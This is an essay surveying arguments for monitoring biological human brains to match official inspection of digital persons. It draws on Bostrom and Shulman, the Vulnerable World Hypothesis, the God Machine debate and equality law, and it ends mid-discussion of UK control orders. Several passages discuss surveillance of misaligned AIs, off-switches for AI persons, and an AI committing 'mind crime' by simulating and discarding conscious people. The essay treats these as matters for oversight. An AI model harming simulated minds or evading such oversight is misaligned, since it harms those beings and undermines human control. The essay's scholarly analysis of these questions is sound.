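# Compulsory Brain Monitoring of Biological Humans to Match the Oversight of Digital Persons

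## Why digital persons might be inspected and biological humans not

Compulsory brain monitoring is a hypothetical policy under which a state would record its citizens' brain activity to learn what they think, feel or intend. One argument for it concerns a possible future society in which some people's minds run on computers instead of biological brains. Whoever controls a computer can, in principle, read what is happening in it. If the authorities may inspect those minds but not biological brains, people of equal standing live under different rules. Monitoring biological brains as well would remove the difference. Almost nobody has defended this exact proposal. Its parts come from writers on global catastrophe, the ethics of AI, equality and the law of mental privacy, most of whom were addressing other questions.

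### Digital persons and uploads

A digital person is a being whose mind runs on a computer and who has the moral standing of a person. To have moral standing, or moral status, is to matter for one's own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates this by comparing a pile of pebbles with a dog. Kicking over the pebbles may wrong whoever stacked them but does not wrong the pile, whereas kicking a dog harms the dog, even if its owner gave permission. Engineers might one day create a digital person by building an AI with the standing of a person, or by copying the structure and working of a particular human brain into software. A digital person made by copying a brain is called an upload.

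*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. An upload has to be an emulation. The report's example of a simulation is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An official who searched the diary model's internal states would therefore learn how the imitation works but very little about the diarist's mind.

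Nobody has made an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal, not even a worm, in which researchers had recorded more than 90 percent of individual neurons at the same time. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. In March 2026 the head of the company Eon Systems appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming in the company's video came from a pre-programmed body, which the brain model only switched on. The foundation argued that a model without the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual is generic and not an upload.

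The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that simulations of fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains are three to eight years away and that a human brain simulation is "likely a few decades" away. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, mapping every synapse in a human brain is currently far from technically or economically feasible.

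Digital persons built as AIs might come sooner, though it is disputed whether anything like today's systems could qualify. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current neural networks are probably not conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the unified, lasting self that grounds personhood. They count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. They also want humans to be able to read AI systems' decisions in court, which raises no privacy question as long as those systems are not persons.

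Recognizing digital minds as persons would not necessarily end official scrutiny of them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask what US law should do if some future AIs became natural persons, the legal category for individual humans. They conclude that the law could recognize these AIs' fundamental rights and still require a reversible off-switch, subject to due process and to periodic or continual safety review.

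### Reasons to look inside computers

The fullest list of reasons for such scrutiny comes from *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper is an outline of short claims, most of them with little argument attached. Bostrom and Shulman put the claims forward "very tentatively" and say that they are not ready to endorse them officially.

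Bostrom and Shulman's concern stems from how numerous and fast digital minds could become. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), they pointed out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so digital minds could vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Those minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once most people and most economic activity are inside computers, a society has to be able to monitor and govern what happens on any hardware that could house a mind, including privately owned machines.

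Their clearest case is hidden cruelty. An owner could create a mind, imprison it, mistreat it, copy it against its will or kill it, all within one machine and with no outward sign. They suggest that digital minds may need some equivalent of the services that protect children from abuse at home. The speed of computation adds to the worry, because at a thousandfold speed-up, a mind locked in a machine on Friday evening would have lived through about seven years by Monday morning.

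Digital persons can also be stolen. A group of copies might earn its living from skills that every copy has, and a state's wealth might consist largely of such skills, so pirating a single copy could ruin either. Because the stolen file is a person, software piracy can amount to kidnapping or human trafficking.

Digital persons might also be inspected to prevent mind crime, a term Bostrom coined in his book *Superintelligence* for harm done to conscious beings that exist only inside another mind's computation. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to predict human behaviour. If the simulations are detailed enough to be conscious, they suffer through the scenarios the AI tests, and the AI then discards them. The entry distinguishes mind crime, which has a victim, from thoughtcrime, the holding of beliefs that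 society forbids. Bostrom and Shulman infer that protective rules may need to monitor and restrict harms that take place entirely within an AI's private thought. They say freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman powers in that area, much as campaign finance laws may limit the political speech of billionaires.

They also want close surveillance of dangerous AIs, meaning those that have criminal intentions or are misaligned, with goals their makers did not intend. They say this is needed during "some phases" of the transition to advanced AI and do not present it as permanent. The last and perhaps broadest reason is that if most citizens live and work inside computers, minimum wages, workplace safety rules, and laws on gambling and drugs would all have to apply there. Rules on copying would too, because someone who can mass-produce minds loyal to one cause could outvote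 everyone else. A state could hardly enforce a limit on copies without some way of counting the minds running on private machines.

These reasons justify different kinds of search. A digital person is the likely victim of abuse or theft, so an inspector checking for those may need to know little more than who is on the machine and whether they want to be there. An inspector looking for mind crime or a plot has to read the digital person's thoughts, because the digital person is the suspect. The reasons also apply unequally to biological humans. Mind crime gives little reason to monitor human brains, since nobody knows of a way for a human to create a separate conscious victim by thinking. Dangerous intentions do give some reason, because humans form them too.

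Bostrom and Shulman do not propose monitoring biological brains. The duty of inspection they describe applies to hardware, and they would make it less intrusive by using an inspector that forgets everything except its verdict. A mind on a computer can be inspected only if someone has arranged for it, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide in a digital world.

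### The same person on a server and in a body

Suppose a woman called Ruth agrees to have her brain copied by some future technique that she survives. Mapping every synapse currently requires fixing a dead brain with chemicals and slicing it into very thin sections. The upload wakes on a server with Ruth's memories, temper and grudge against a former employer. That evening, Ruth and the upload separately imagine poisoning the office coffee.

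The upload's fantasy is a sequence of states in a computer, and under a regime of hardware inspection an official may read it. Nobody records the activity in Ruth's neurons, so the police will learn of her fantasy only if she talks, writes something down or buys the poison. Only the upload might get a visit from an official, even though on this first evening she and Ruth have the same character, the same history up to the copying and nearly the same thought.

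This unequal treatment is not necessarily unjust. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a difference in substrate, the physical stuff a mind runs on, makes no difference to moral status. But they add that equal status does not require the same treatment in every respect, and that minds which are easier to copy may need different rules on reproduction. A government could therefore defend the difference by pointing to something the upload can do and Ruth cannot, such as turning herself into a thousand people overnight. That ability might justify counting the upload's copies, but it is less clear whether it would justify reading her fantasies.

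If the defence fails, the state could end the inequality in three ways. The first is to inspect both women. "Levelling up" usually means improving the position of the worse-off, but here it means monitoring biological humans as closely as digital persons, so Ruth would lose her privacy and the upload would regain none. The second is to inspect neither, which would give the upload the same privacy as Ruth but deprive a mind locked in somebody's private machine of its best chance of rescue. The third is to inspect both more narrowly, so that officials learn, for instance, whether either woman is preparing a mass killing and nothing else. However, there may be no way to search a living brain as narrowly as a server, in which case the rule would be equal in wording but not in effect.

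### Watching behaviour, recording brains and changing them

Behavioural monitoring records what someone says and does, while neural monitoring records brain activity to infer what they think, feel or intend. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, an imagined scheme in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, is purely behavioural. It would catch someone buying poison but not imagining doing so. Even if a society adopted the scheme for everyone, biological humans' thoughts would stay private while those of digital persons could still be inspected. A good argument for cameras is therefore not enough to justify brain scanners, whose defenders must also show that scanners would reveal something important that the cameras miss.

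Neural and behavioural monitoring are harder to separate by what an observer can learn. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could violate privacy merely by thinking, if it built an accurate model of somebody's inner thoughts from public behaviour alone. *Neurorights, Mental Privacy, and Mind Reading* distinguishes natural, digital and neurotechnological mind reading and finds parallels among the threats they pose to privacy. Anyone who objects to the state knowing what people think should therefore worry about some behavioural monitoring too, whereas an objection to being made to wear a sensor on the head applies only to neural monitoring.

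Intervention changes the brain, or the motives that arise from it, whether or not anybody has read the brain first. Common definitions cover both reading and intervention. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *The Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which introduces a recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, defines neurotechnologies as tools that can "measure, analyse or influence" the nervous system. Bostrom and Shulman similarly write of "engineering and inspecting" the motivations of AIs "or of humans". Elsewhere they foresee fairly fine-grained direct control of human motivation, and they list governments that coerce people into loyalty among its dangers.

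Inspecting Ruth's thoughts would reveal her fantasy, which is different from intervening to stop her from having it. Some philosophers have argued for compulsory moral enhancement, by drugs or other biological means, partly to avert catastrophe. That idea doesn't support recording anyone's thoughts, since a drug that made everyone kinder would work without brain scans. For the upload, inspection and intervention are much harder to separate, because whoever has full control of her server can both read and edit her goals. A law that permitted inspection would therefore need a separate safeguard against tampering.

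Some writers on catastrophic risk would accept near-total monitoring if nothing else could stop a few people from destroying civilization. An egalitarian could support brain monitoring by arguing that if it is fair to inspect the upload, it is fair to inspect Ruth. Defenders of the inner forum, the sphere of unexpressed thought that human rights law places beyond the state's reach, would bar officials from inspecting Ruth's mind and, if they extend the protection to digital persons, the upload's as well. Others look for a form of inspection narrow enough for both women to tolerate. Much of the disagreement is factual. People dispute whether any instrument can read a living brain as an inspector reads a server, whether a killer's thoughts would give usable warning without casting suspicion on many innocent people, how people would think and talk once they knew of the monitoring, and who would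 end up controlling it. But people who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether the state may ever inspect unspoken thoughts, and about whether equality is worth having when it makes Ruth worse off without benefiting the upload.

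## The security case for monitoring everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents the most developed security argument for monitoring a whole population. The argument concerns humans and present-day states, and Bostrom does not extend it to uploads or brain reading.

### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy.

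An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his main example, which he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers in this scenario that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

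Szilard would want to keep his discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. If the government closed every physics department, the students it threw out would wonder what it was afraid of, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would be just as hard, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

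Deterrence fails because it works only on people who fear punishment. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of those who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer severely for it, so the certainty of capture would not stop them. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or just curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, that is more than 8,000. If a few hundred of them each destroyed a city, they could bring down civilization without cooperating.

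The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalizes from this example, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some people belong to the apocalyptic residual. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

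The case for monitoring everyone rests on what Bostrom calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as easy nukes, in which mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, because the other dangers he describes don't call for watching individuals. A new weapon might tempt a powerful state to strike first, but watching citizens does little to prevent that and might make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their own populations. A great many people might also each do a little damage, as they do with greenhouse gases, but emissions build up slowly enough for a state to punish polluters afterwards.

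Policing would have to be almost perfect against these threats. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilization, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a change of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That removes a tenth of the risk if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and a twentieth if it spans six. By the same arithmetic, any form of monitoring, including one that reads brains, would remove only between a sixth and a third of the risk if it stopped nine attackers in ten.

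### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates sufficient policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device hung around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest.

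People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both AI systems and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of ways a state could use such a system.

The tag would let police watch what people type and what appears on their screens, so they would not need to break encryption. But it records behaviour, not brain activity, so it would not detect a massacre that someone planned entirely in their head.

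Bostrom suggests that the system may soon be affordable. He writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not say whether he means nominal GDP, which converts each country's output at market exchange rates, or GDP adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. That is just under 1 per cent of nominal world GDP, now roughly $120 trillion, and less than 0.6 per cent of adjusted GDP, which is above $200 trillion. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people and a nominal world GDP of a little under $90 trillion, the share was about 1.2 per cent, so the claim was then true only for adjusted GDP.

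The $140 is a supposition rather than an estimate. It comes to $140,000 a year for every thousand people, which has to pay for their devices, data and computing as well as the officers. Staffing one officer's post around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so the price is realistic only if software filters out nearly everything recorded. The burden would also be very uneven, since $140 is 14 per cent of output in a country that produces $1,000 per person per year. The sum covers monitoring by camera, and Bostrom gives no price for recording brains.

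He says the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He lists several reasons against it, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people guarded and bland, and he gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build the Panopticon. But he argues against waiting until a threat appears, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A state might therefore have to build it early and leave it mostly unused, even at the risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

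He also argues that every country would have to take part. If a single person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country without effective controls would endanger all the others. He compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If the argument is extended to brain monitoring, every country would have to take part in that too, because dangerous people could move to any country that opted out.

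### From cameras to brains

According to Bostrom, whether police could stop an attack in time depends on how long it takes, how observable the steps are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that the state does not want to prohibit. Cameras could therefore fail if the attack takes seconds, involves nothing they can pick up, or looks like ordinary work. A virologist who grows a dangerous strain to test a vaccine and one who grows it to release it may do exactly the same things at the bench until the last day. To stop only the second, the state might then need to know what each of them intends.

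This is the best security argument for brain monitoring, and it has nearly the same form as Bostrom's own. If preventing catastrophe justifies cameras, and cameras would miss some catastrophes, the same goal seems to justify whatever would catch the rest. But the hypothesis supports going beyond cameras only for a narrow set of technologies.

Reading an attacker's brain helps only if the intention forms well before the act, so it gives almost no warning of an impulsive attack. Someone who plans for weeks will usually look things up, buy materials or rehearse, all of which the freedom tag would record. Brain monitoring therefore adds most when a person plans for a long time entirely in their head and then acts with whatever is already in the house. The "easy nukes" scenario comes close to this, since after the first explosions everybody would know the recipe and own the ingredients. But the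 attacker would still have to arrange glass, metal and a battery in a particular way, which software could learn to recognize. The state would need an earlier sign only if the assembly took less time than the police response.

The virologists are a better example, but their example does not justify monitoring everyone. Only trained people with access to a laboratory can do what they do, and Bostrom recommends screening and monitoring such people while a technology is still hard to use. The case for universal monitoring requires an attack that almost anybody could carry out. The case for brain monitoring also requires that the attack be indistinguishable from something ordinary people do all the time. A technology could have both properties, but the hypothesis is only that the urn contains some black ball, which need not be of this kind.

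Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of current technology could plausibly already protect against "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities. Brain monitoring would be needed for only part of the rest, and nobody has estimated how large that part is. The security case for reading brains is therefore weaker than the case for cameras, although the intrusion is greater. Bostrom also limits his argument to suppressing activities that a very large majority very strongly disapproves of. A brain scanner would pick up much more, including passing thoughts that people never act on.

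Detecting an intention also doesn't stop the act. If an attacker sets off a bomb ten seconds after deciding to, even a perfect brain scanner would alert the police at about the time of the explosion. To prevent such an attack, the device would have to block the decision as well as read it.

### A machine that reads and blocks

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who share Bostrom's worry about catastrophe, have imagined such a device. In Persson and Savulescu (2011), *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they argued that humans now have the means to wipe out life on Earth and that moral education alone would probably not stop them from doing so. They proposed using biological means to enhance moral traits such as altruism. A year later, in Savulescu and Persson (2012), *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, they introduced the God Machine, which leaves people's characters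 alone but prevents them from doing terrible things.

In the story, set in 2050, scientists have altered the genes of human embryos so that each neuron sends out a signal when it fires and responds to light of a matching frequency. A worldwide network collects the signals and passes them to an immensely powerful computer, which follows everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions and can change them within nanoseconds. The computer could inspect Ruth's neurons as easily as an official can inspect the server that runs her upload.

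In the story, the machine rarely changes anyone's mind. When somebody intends to murder and is certain to act on it, the machine makes that person "change their mind", and they take the change for a natural revulsion at killing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as small lies and infidelity. The machine itself chose to prevent only acts that would have led to imprisonment, and the prisons close. Some citizens, the "freedom lovers", take extra moral training until they have no wicked intentions for the machine to remove, and so regard themselves as completely free.

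Savulescu and Persson first compare people who join voluntarily to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. His order expressed his autonomy even though he later begged his men to untie him. But murderers would seldom volunteer, so ending serious crime would mean connecting some people against their will. Savulescu and Persson accept that this would override those people's autonomy, but argue that the benefit to everyone else outweighs the loss. They appeal to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over people against their will to prevent harm to others.

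Other philosophers disagree about this trade. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the literature, quotes DeGrazia's warning against exaggerating the value of freedom and Bronstein's doubt that moral perfection is worth giving up autonomy on a large scale. Savulescu and Persson can defend the trade more easily than a real government could, because they stipulate that the machine always works.

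### Freedom with the door locked

John Harris, a philosopher at Manchester, has been the God Machine's most persistent critic. Drawing on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he argues that being able to do right has little worth without the freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu reply with an argument that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Suppose you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have forced that decision if you had started to make the wrong one. You could not have decided otherwise, but the mechanism stayed idle, and you decided for the same reasons you would have without it. It seems odd to deny you credit because of an intervention that never happened. Frankfurt concluded that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. If he was right, people who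 behave decently under the God Machine act freely and deserve praise, since it never interferes with them.

Harris compares them to a man in a room who does not know that the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu answer that if he wants to stay and never tries the door, he stays freely. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, responds with cases in which people lose something without noticing. In one, officials secretly cancel your passport, and you never try to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable. Somebody swaps the painkillers for sugar pills, and she dies naturally without reaching for them. Harris thinks both people have obviously lost a freedom, even if they never find out.

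The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Persson and Savulescu argue that the man stays freely, while Harris points out that the man has lost the option to leave. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that their mechanism leaves people unable to decide to do wrong, but they deny that the freedom to commit atrocities is worth much. Harris's examples don't settle whether it is, because the options to travel and to control one's own death are valuable in a way that the option to torture a child is not. Pugh (2017) makes a similar point in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*. He suggests that an Aristotelian reading of the freedom to fall may help the idea withstand the God Machine example, but that its defenders must still explain why the value of people behaving morally does not outweigh that freedom.

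Harris also objects that people under the machine could not learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from smaller ones, such as petty theft and tax evasion. (This is more lenient than the 2012 story, in which the machine blocked anything that would have led to prison, as tax evasion sometimes does.) They think that whatever someone might learn from the worst acts, such as torture, is not worth the harm to the victim. This seems right, and Harris's objection would be stronger against a machine that policed minor wrongs.

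His question about who would regulate, challenge or review the machine is harder to answer. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which could decide borderline cases and forbid other acts if they became too common. But some acts would be forbidden irrevocably, including killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented, and others would be permitted irrevocably. If members of the assembly were about to vote to change the status of one of these acts, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit by arguing that democracies make terrible mistakes, and cite Hitler's rise to power.

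That proposal protects against a wicked assembly, but if whoever wrote the permanent entries made a mistake or drafted them to suit themselves, the assembly could not correct the list, because its members could not decide to. Harris adds that a machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself, and might reach a monstrous conclusion. His example is a machine that concludes that sight leads people into temptation and engineers all future children to be blind.

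In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow takes the worry about power further, using Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. On this account, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates everyone in the same way, since the technique that stops a murder could control people's motives generally. People who behave well are still dominated, and Frankfurt's point about idle mechanisms doesn't answer the objection, because Pettit's slave is unfree even while the master does nothing.

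### God's knowledge and the right to privacy

Persson and Savulescu also argue that the God Machine would not violate a right to privacy by reading minds, because people may have no such right. Billions of people believe in a God who knows everything, including their thoughts, yet according to Persson and Savulescu nobody complains that God invades their privacy. If humans had a right to privacy that covered their thoughts, an omniscient God would necessarily violate it and so could not be perfectly good. Believers hold that God is both, so Persson and Savulescu conclude that "perhaps the right to privacy should be rejected".

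The argument gives an atheist no reason to abandon the right to privacy. It challenges believers only if that right must hold against everyone, including God, and rights to control information don't usually work that way. A patient who tells her doctor everything keeps her right to withhold it from her employer. A believer can likewise accept that God knows her thoughts and consistently deny that the police may know them.

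She might add that God, unlike a computer, will not malfunction or fall into the wrong hands. Persson and Savulescu anticipate this objection and reply that a God who permits the torture of innocent children gives people some reason to doubt his goodness, so the machine might be more reliable. But doubts about God do not make a computer trustworthy, and at most they show that believers should be as wary of God as everyone else is of the machine.

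### Finding the intention

The God Machine has to distinguish a murderous intention from mental states that resemble one. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, questions whether this is intelligible, given established views of how beliefs, desires, intentions and actions are related. An intention to kill usually comes after a desire and before an act. Someone who intends to poison a rival wants him dead and believes that the poison will work. Many people briefly want a rival dead without forming any intention to kill him, and a person can imagine poisoning a rival's coffee without wanting to do it.

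Savulescu and Persson are inconsistent about when the machine steps in. In the 2012 story, it acts once a person has formed an immoral intention and will inevitably carry it out. In 2016, it acts when someone is about to decide, or immediately afterwards. The 2012 article also says that people can still form immoral intentions but cannot act on them, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that removes those intentions. It is also unclear what exactly the machine would remove. If it deleted the intention but left the desire and the belief, the person might form the same intention again a minute later. If it deleted the desire too, it would change the person much more than Savulescu and Persson suggest.

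Another of Young's objections is that citizens who know the machine makes murder impossible can't credit themselves or one another for not committing it. In the ordinary world, people can deserve that credit because they know they could have committed murder. Frankfurt's example avoids the problem only because the person in it doesn't know about the mechanism.

Persson and Savulescu imagine the machine to find out whether anything could rationally justify the revulsion most people feel at the idea. They do not propose building it, and think it unlikely to exist in the foreseeable future, "if ever". Sparrow doubts that the thought experiment can teach much about more mundane technologies, since it leaves out everything that makes them dangerous.

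### If the machine could only watch

Without the power to change minds, the God Machine would be a system of compulsory brain monitoring. Several objections to it would then lose their force, because people could still decide to do wrong and carry it out. They would keep the freedom to fall, the chance to learn from their mistakes, and the credit for not killing anyone. But Frankfurt's argument, which is used to defend the machine's interventions, would not justify the monitoring. It concerns a mechanism that stays idle in people who behave well, whereas the monitoring goes on in everyone all the time.

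The argument from God's omniscience applies unchanged to monitoring because it concerns knowing thoughts, not altering them. It is therefore the part of Persson and Savulescu's case most relevant to monitoring, but also the easiest for an opponent to reject. Young's question about intentions applies too, since a monitor that reported Ruth's fantasy as a plot would be as mistaken as a machine that erased it.

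Savulescu and Persson's claim that the benefits outweigh the loss is much harder to sustain for a brain monitor. Their God Machine is stipulated to prevent every murder, whereas a monitor only produces warnings that somebody has to act on in time. In their story, no official needs to learn what anybody was thinking, and the prisons are empty. A monitor would have to report its findings to someone, and the state would then have to question, restrain or lock up people who had not yet done anything, some of them because of false alarms.

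A monitor would at least leave the assembly free to vote, since it could not change members' minds as they were about to amend the rules. But unless the law exempted members, the monitor would record each member's thoughts during the vote, and whoever held those records would have power over their own supervisors.

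## The equality case for the same inspection of every person

The equality case starts from a society in which officials already inspect the thoughts of digital persons. On this view, exempting biological humans requires justification, even if reading their brains would not prevent any attacks. The security case, by contrast, depends on whether brain reading would prevent attacks that cameras miss.

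### The argument in steps

Put together from its parts, the argument runs:

1. Two persons with the same kind of mind have equal moral status, whatever their minds run on.
2. Having officials inspect one's thoughts is a serious burden.
3. A state may put a serious burden on one person and spare another of equal status only if a relevant difference between them justifies it.
4. Substrate is not a relevant difference, and neither is anything else that separates digital persons from biological humans.
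5. The state must therefore inspect both or neither.
6. Safety rules out inspecting neither.
7. The state must therefore inspect both.

Bostrom and Shulman accept the claim about moral status. Since they want society to monitor any hardware that could house a mind, they would presumably agree that the state cannot exempt everyone from inspection. But they do not conclude that every person should face the same inspection, and they think that differences other than substrate can matter. Persson and Savulescu, who doubt that people have a right to keep their thoughts private, might deny that inspection is a serious burden.

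The argument requires compulsory brain scanning even if the scanners would prevent nothing. Suppose every plot begins on a server. The safety premise then requires inspecting the servers, and the equality premise rules out inspecting only the servers, so Ruth has to wear a scanner that protects nobody. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say which premise is wrong.

### Equal status, different treatment

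Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which beings with "the same functionality and the same conscious experience" that "differ only in the substrate of their implementation" "have the same moral status". The equality argument also needs their companion principle, which treats differences in ontogeny (how a being came to exist) the same way, because Ruth was born and her upload was made by copying. They want these principles mainly to stop digital minds from becoming an abused caste, and they allow that a society may have to limit the principles to reach a settlement most people can accept.

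They give examples of how equal status can allow unequal treatment. A doctor with one life-saving treatment might give it to the younger of two patients with the same status, because the younger will benefit more. Parents have obligations to their own children that they do not have to other people's. A state might restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them.

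The two patients are the closest parallel to Ruth and the upload, because the two women have different interests in inspection. An inspector might free the upload from a private machine, whereas Ruth would gain from inspection only if it made her safer. The chance of freeing the upload is a reason to check who is on a server, but it is not a reason to read the upload's fantasies.

An upload's readability does not by itself justify inspecting her more than a biological human, though a defender of unequal inspection might argue that it is a relevant difference, like her ability to copy herself. That ability matters because of what she could do to other people with it, and being readable gives her no such power. Police can hear more through the wall of a tent than through that of a house, but that alone does not weaken a camper's claim to a private conversation.

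The choice between inspecting both and inspecting neither also leaves out compensation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe something to misaligned AIs that it restricts for public safety, and that it could store copies of them and compensate them once the need for intense precautions has passed. A state could likewise keep inspecting the upload and pay her for it. Some people will reply that no payment makes up for losing the privacy of one's thoughts, but if that is true, it is also a reason not to take that privacy from Ruth.

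### Rules that bind the people who make them

*Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), a U.S. Supreme Court case about advertisements on trucks, contains a political argument for sharing the burden that doesn't depend on valuing equality for its own sake. The company ran about 1,900 trucks in New York City and sold space on their sides for posters. The city let businesses advertise their own goods on their delivery vehicles but banned advertising for anyone else, and a magistrate fined the company. The company argued that a poster distracts drivers equally whoever owns the truck. The Court upheld the ban. Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that a city may remove one kind of distraction and leave alone what may be greater ones, such as the displays in Times Square.

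Justice Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain why he preferred striking down rules as unequal to striking them down for violating due process. A due process ruling often leaves every level of government unable to regulate the conduct, while an equality ruling lets the city regulate it if the rule applies more broadly. He thought there was "no more effective practical guaranty against arbitrary and unreasonable government" than to make officials impose on everybody whatever they would impose on a minority. Officials who can pick a few targets escape the "political retribution" that would follow if they burdened more people. His example was the great New York newspapers, which also advertised on vehicles, so a ban on all such advertising would have had to overcome their opposition.

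On this view, Ruth's scanner might protect the upload even if it never caught a criminal. Biological humans would be unlikely to tolerate careless or cruel inspectors if those inspectors read their minds too, and Ruth could vote against such treatment.

Extending inspection to everyone helps restrain it only if the people who make the rule would feel its effects. While biological humans are the majority and only digital persons are inspected, including humans would give most voters a new reason to keep inspection mild. But according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, digital minds could become so numerous that humans would be a tiny electoral minority. Most voters would then already be under inspection and have reason to restrain it, so monitoring Ruth would add almost no further restraint. Ruth would also have to wear a device on her head or have one implanted in it,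 a burden none of those voters would share.

The argument is also weaker if monitoring a brain is much less intrusive than inspecting a server. Suppose Ruth's scanner reveals little more than whether she is angry or asleep, while the upload's inspector can read every sentence the upload thinks. Ruth could then vote for a harsh inspection law that barely affects her and tell the upload that it applies to everybody. The upload might be worse off than under open discrimination, because she could no longer make her best complaint, that the law singles her out. Jackson wanted laws to be "equal in operation", and this one would burden the upload far more than Ruth.

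Justice Jackson's own vote shows how easily a government can escape the requirement of equal treatment. He accepted that the forbidden posters were no more dangerous than the permitted ones, but upheld the ban because he saw a real difference between doing something in one's own interest and doing it for hire. By that standard, a judge should have little trouble finding a relevant difference between a brain and a server.

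### Foreign suspects and British citizens

Britain has extended a security measure from an unpopular minority to everybody. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the government detain without trial foreign nationals whom it suspected of international terrorism but could not deport, for instance because they might face torture at home. British citizens under the same suspicion stayed free. The government had used the power against 17 people by January 2005, according to Statewatch's *Statement by Home Secretary on "control orders"* (2005).

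In December 2004 the Law Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled by eight to one in *A v Home Secretary* that the power was disproportionate and discriminatory. They reasoned that British nationals could be terrorists too, so detaining foreigners could not have been necessary if the state could manage without detaining Britons. Anderson (2012) summarizes this reasoning in *Control Orders in 2011*, his final review of the measures that followed.

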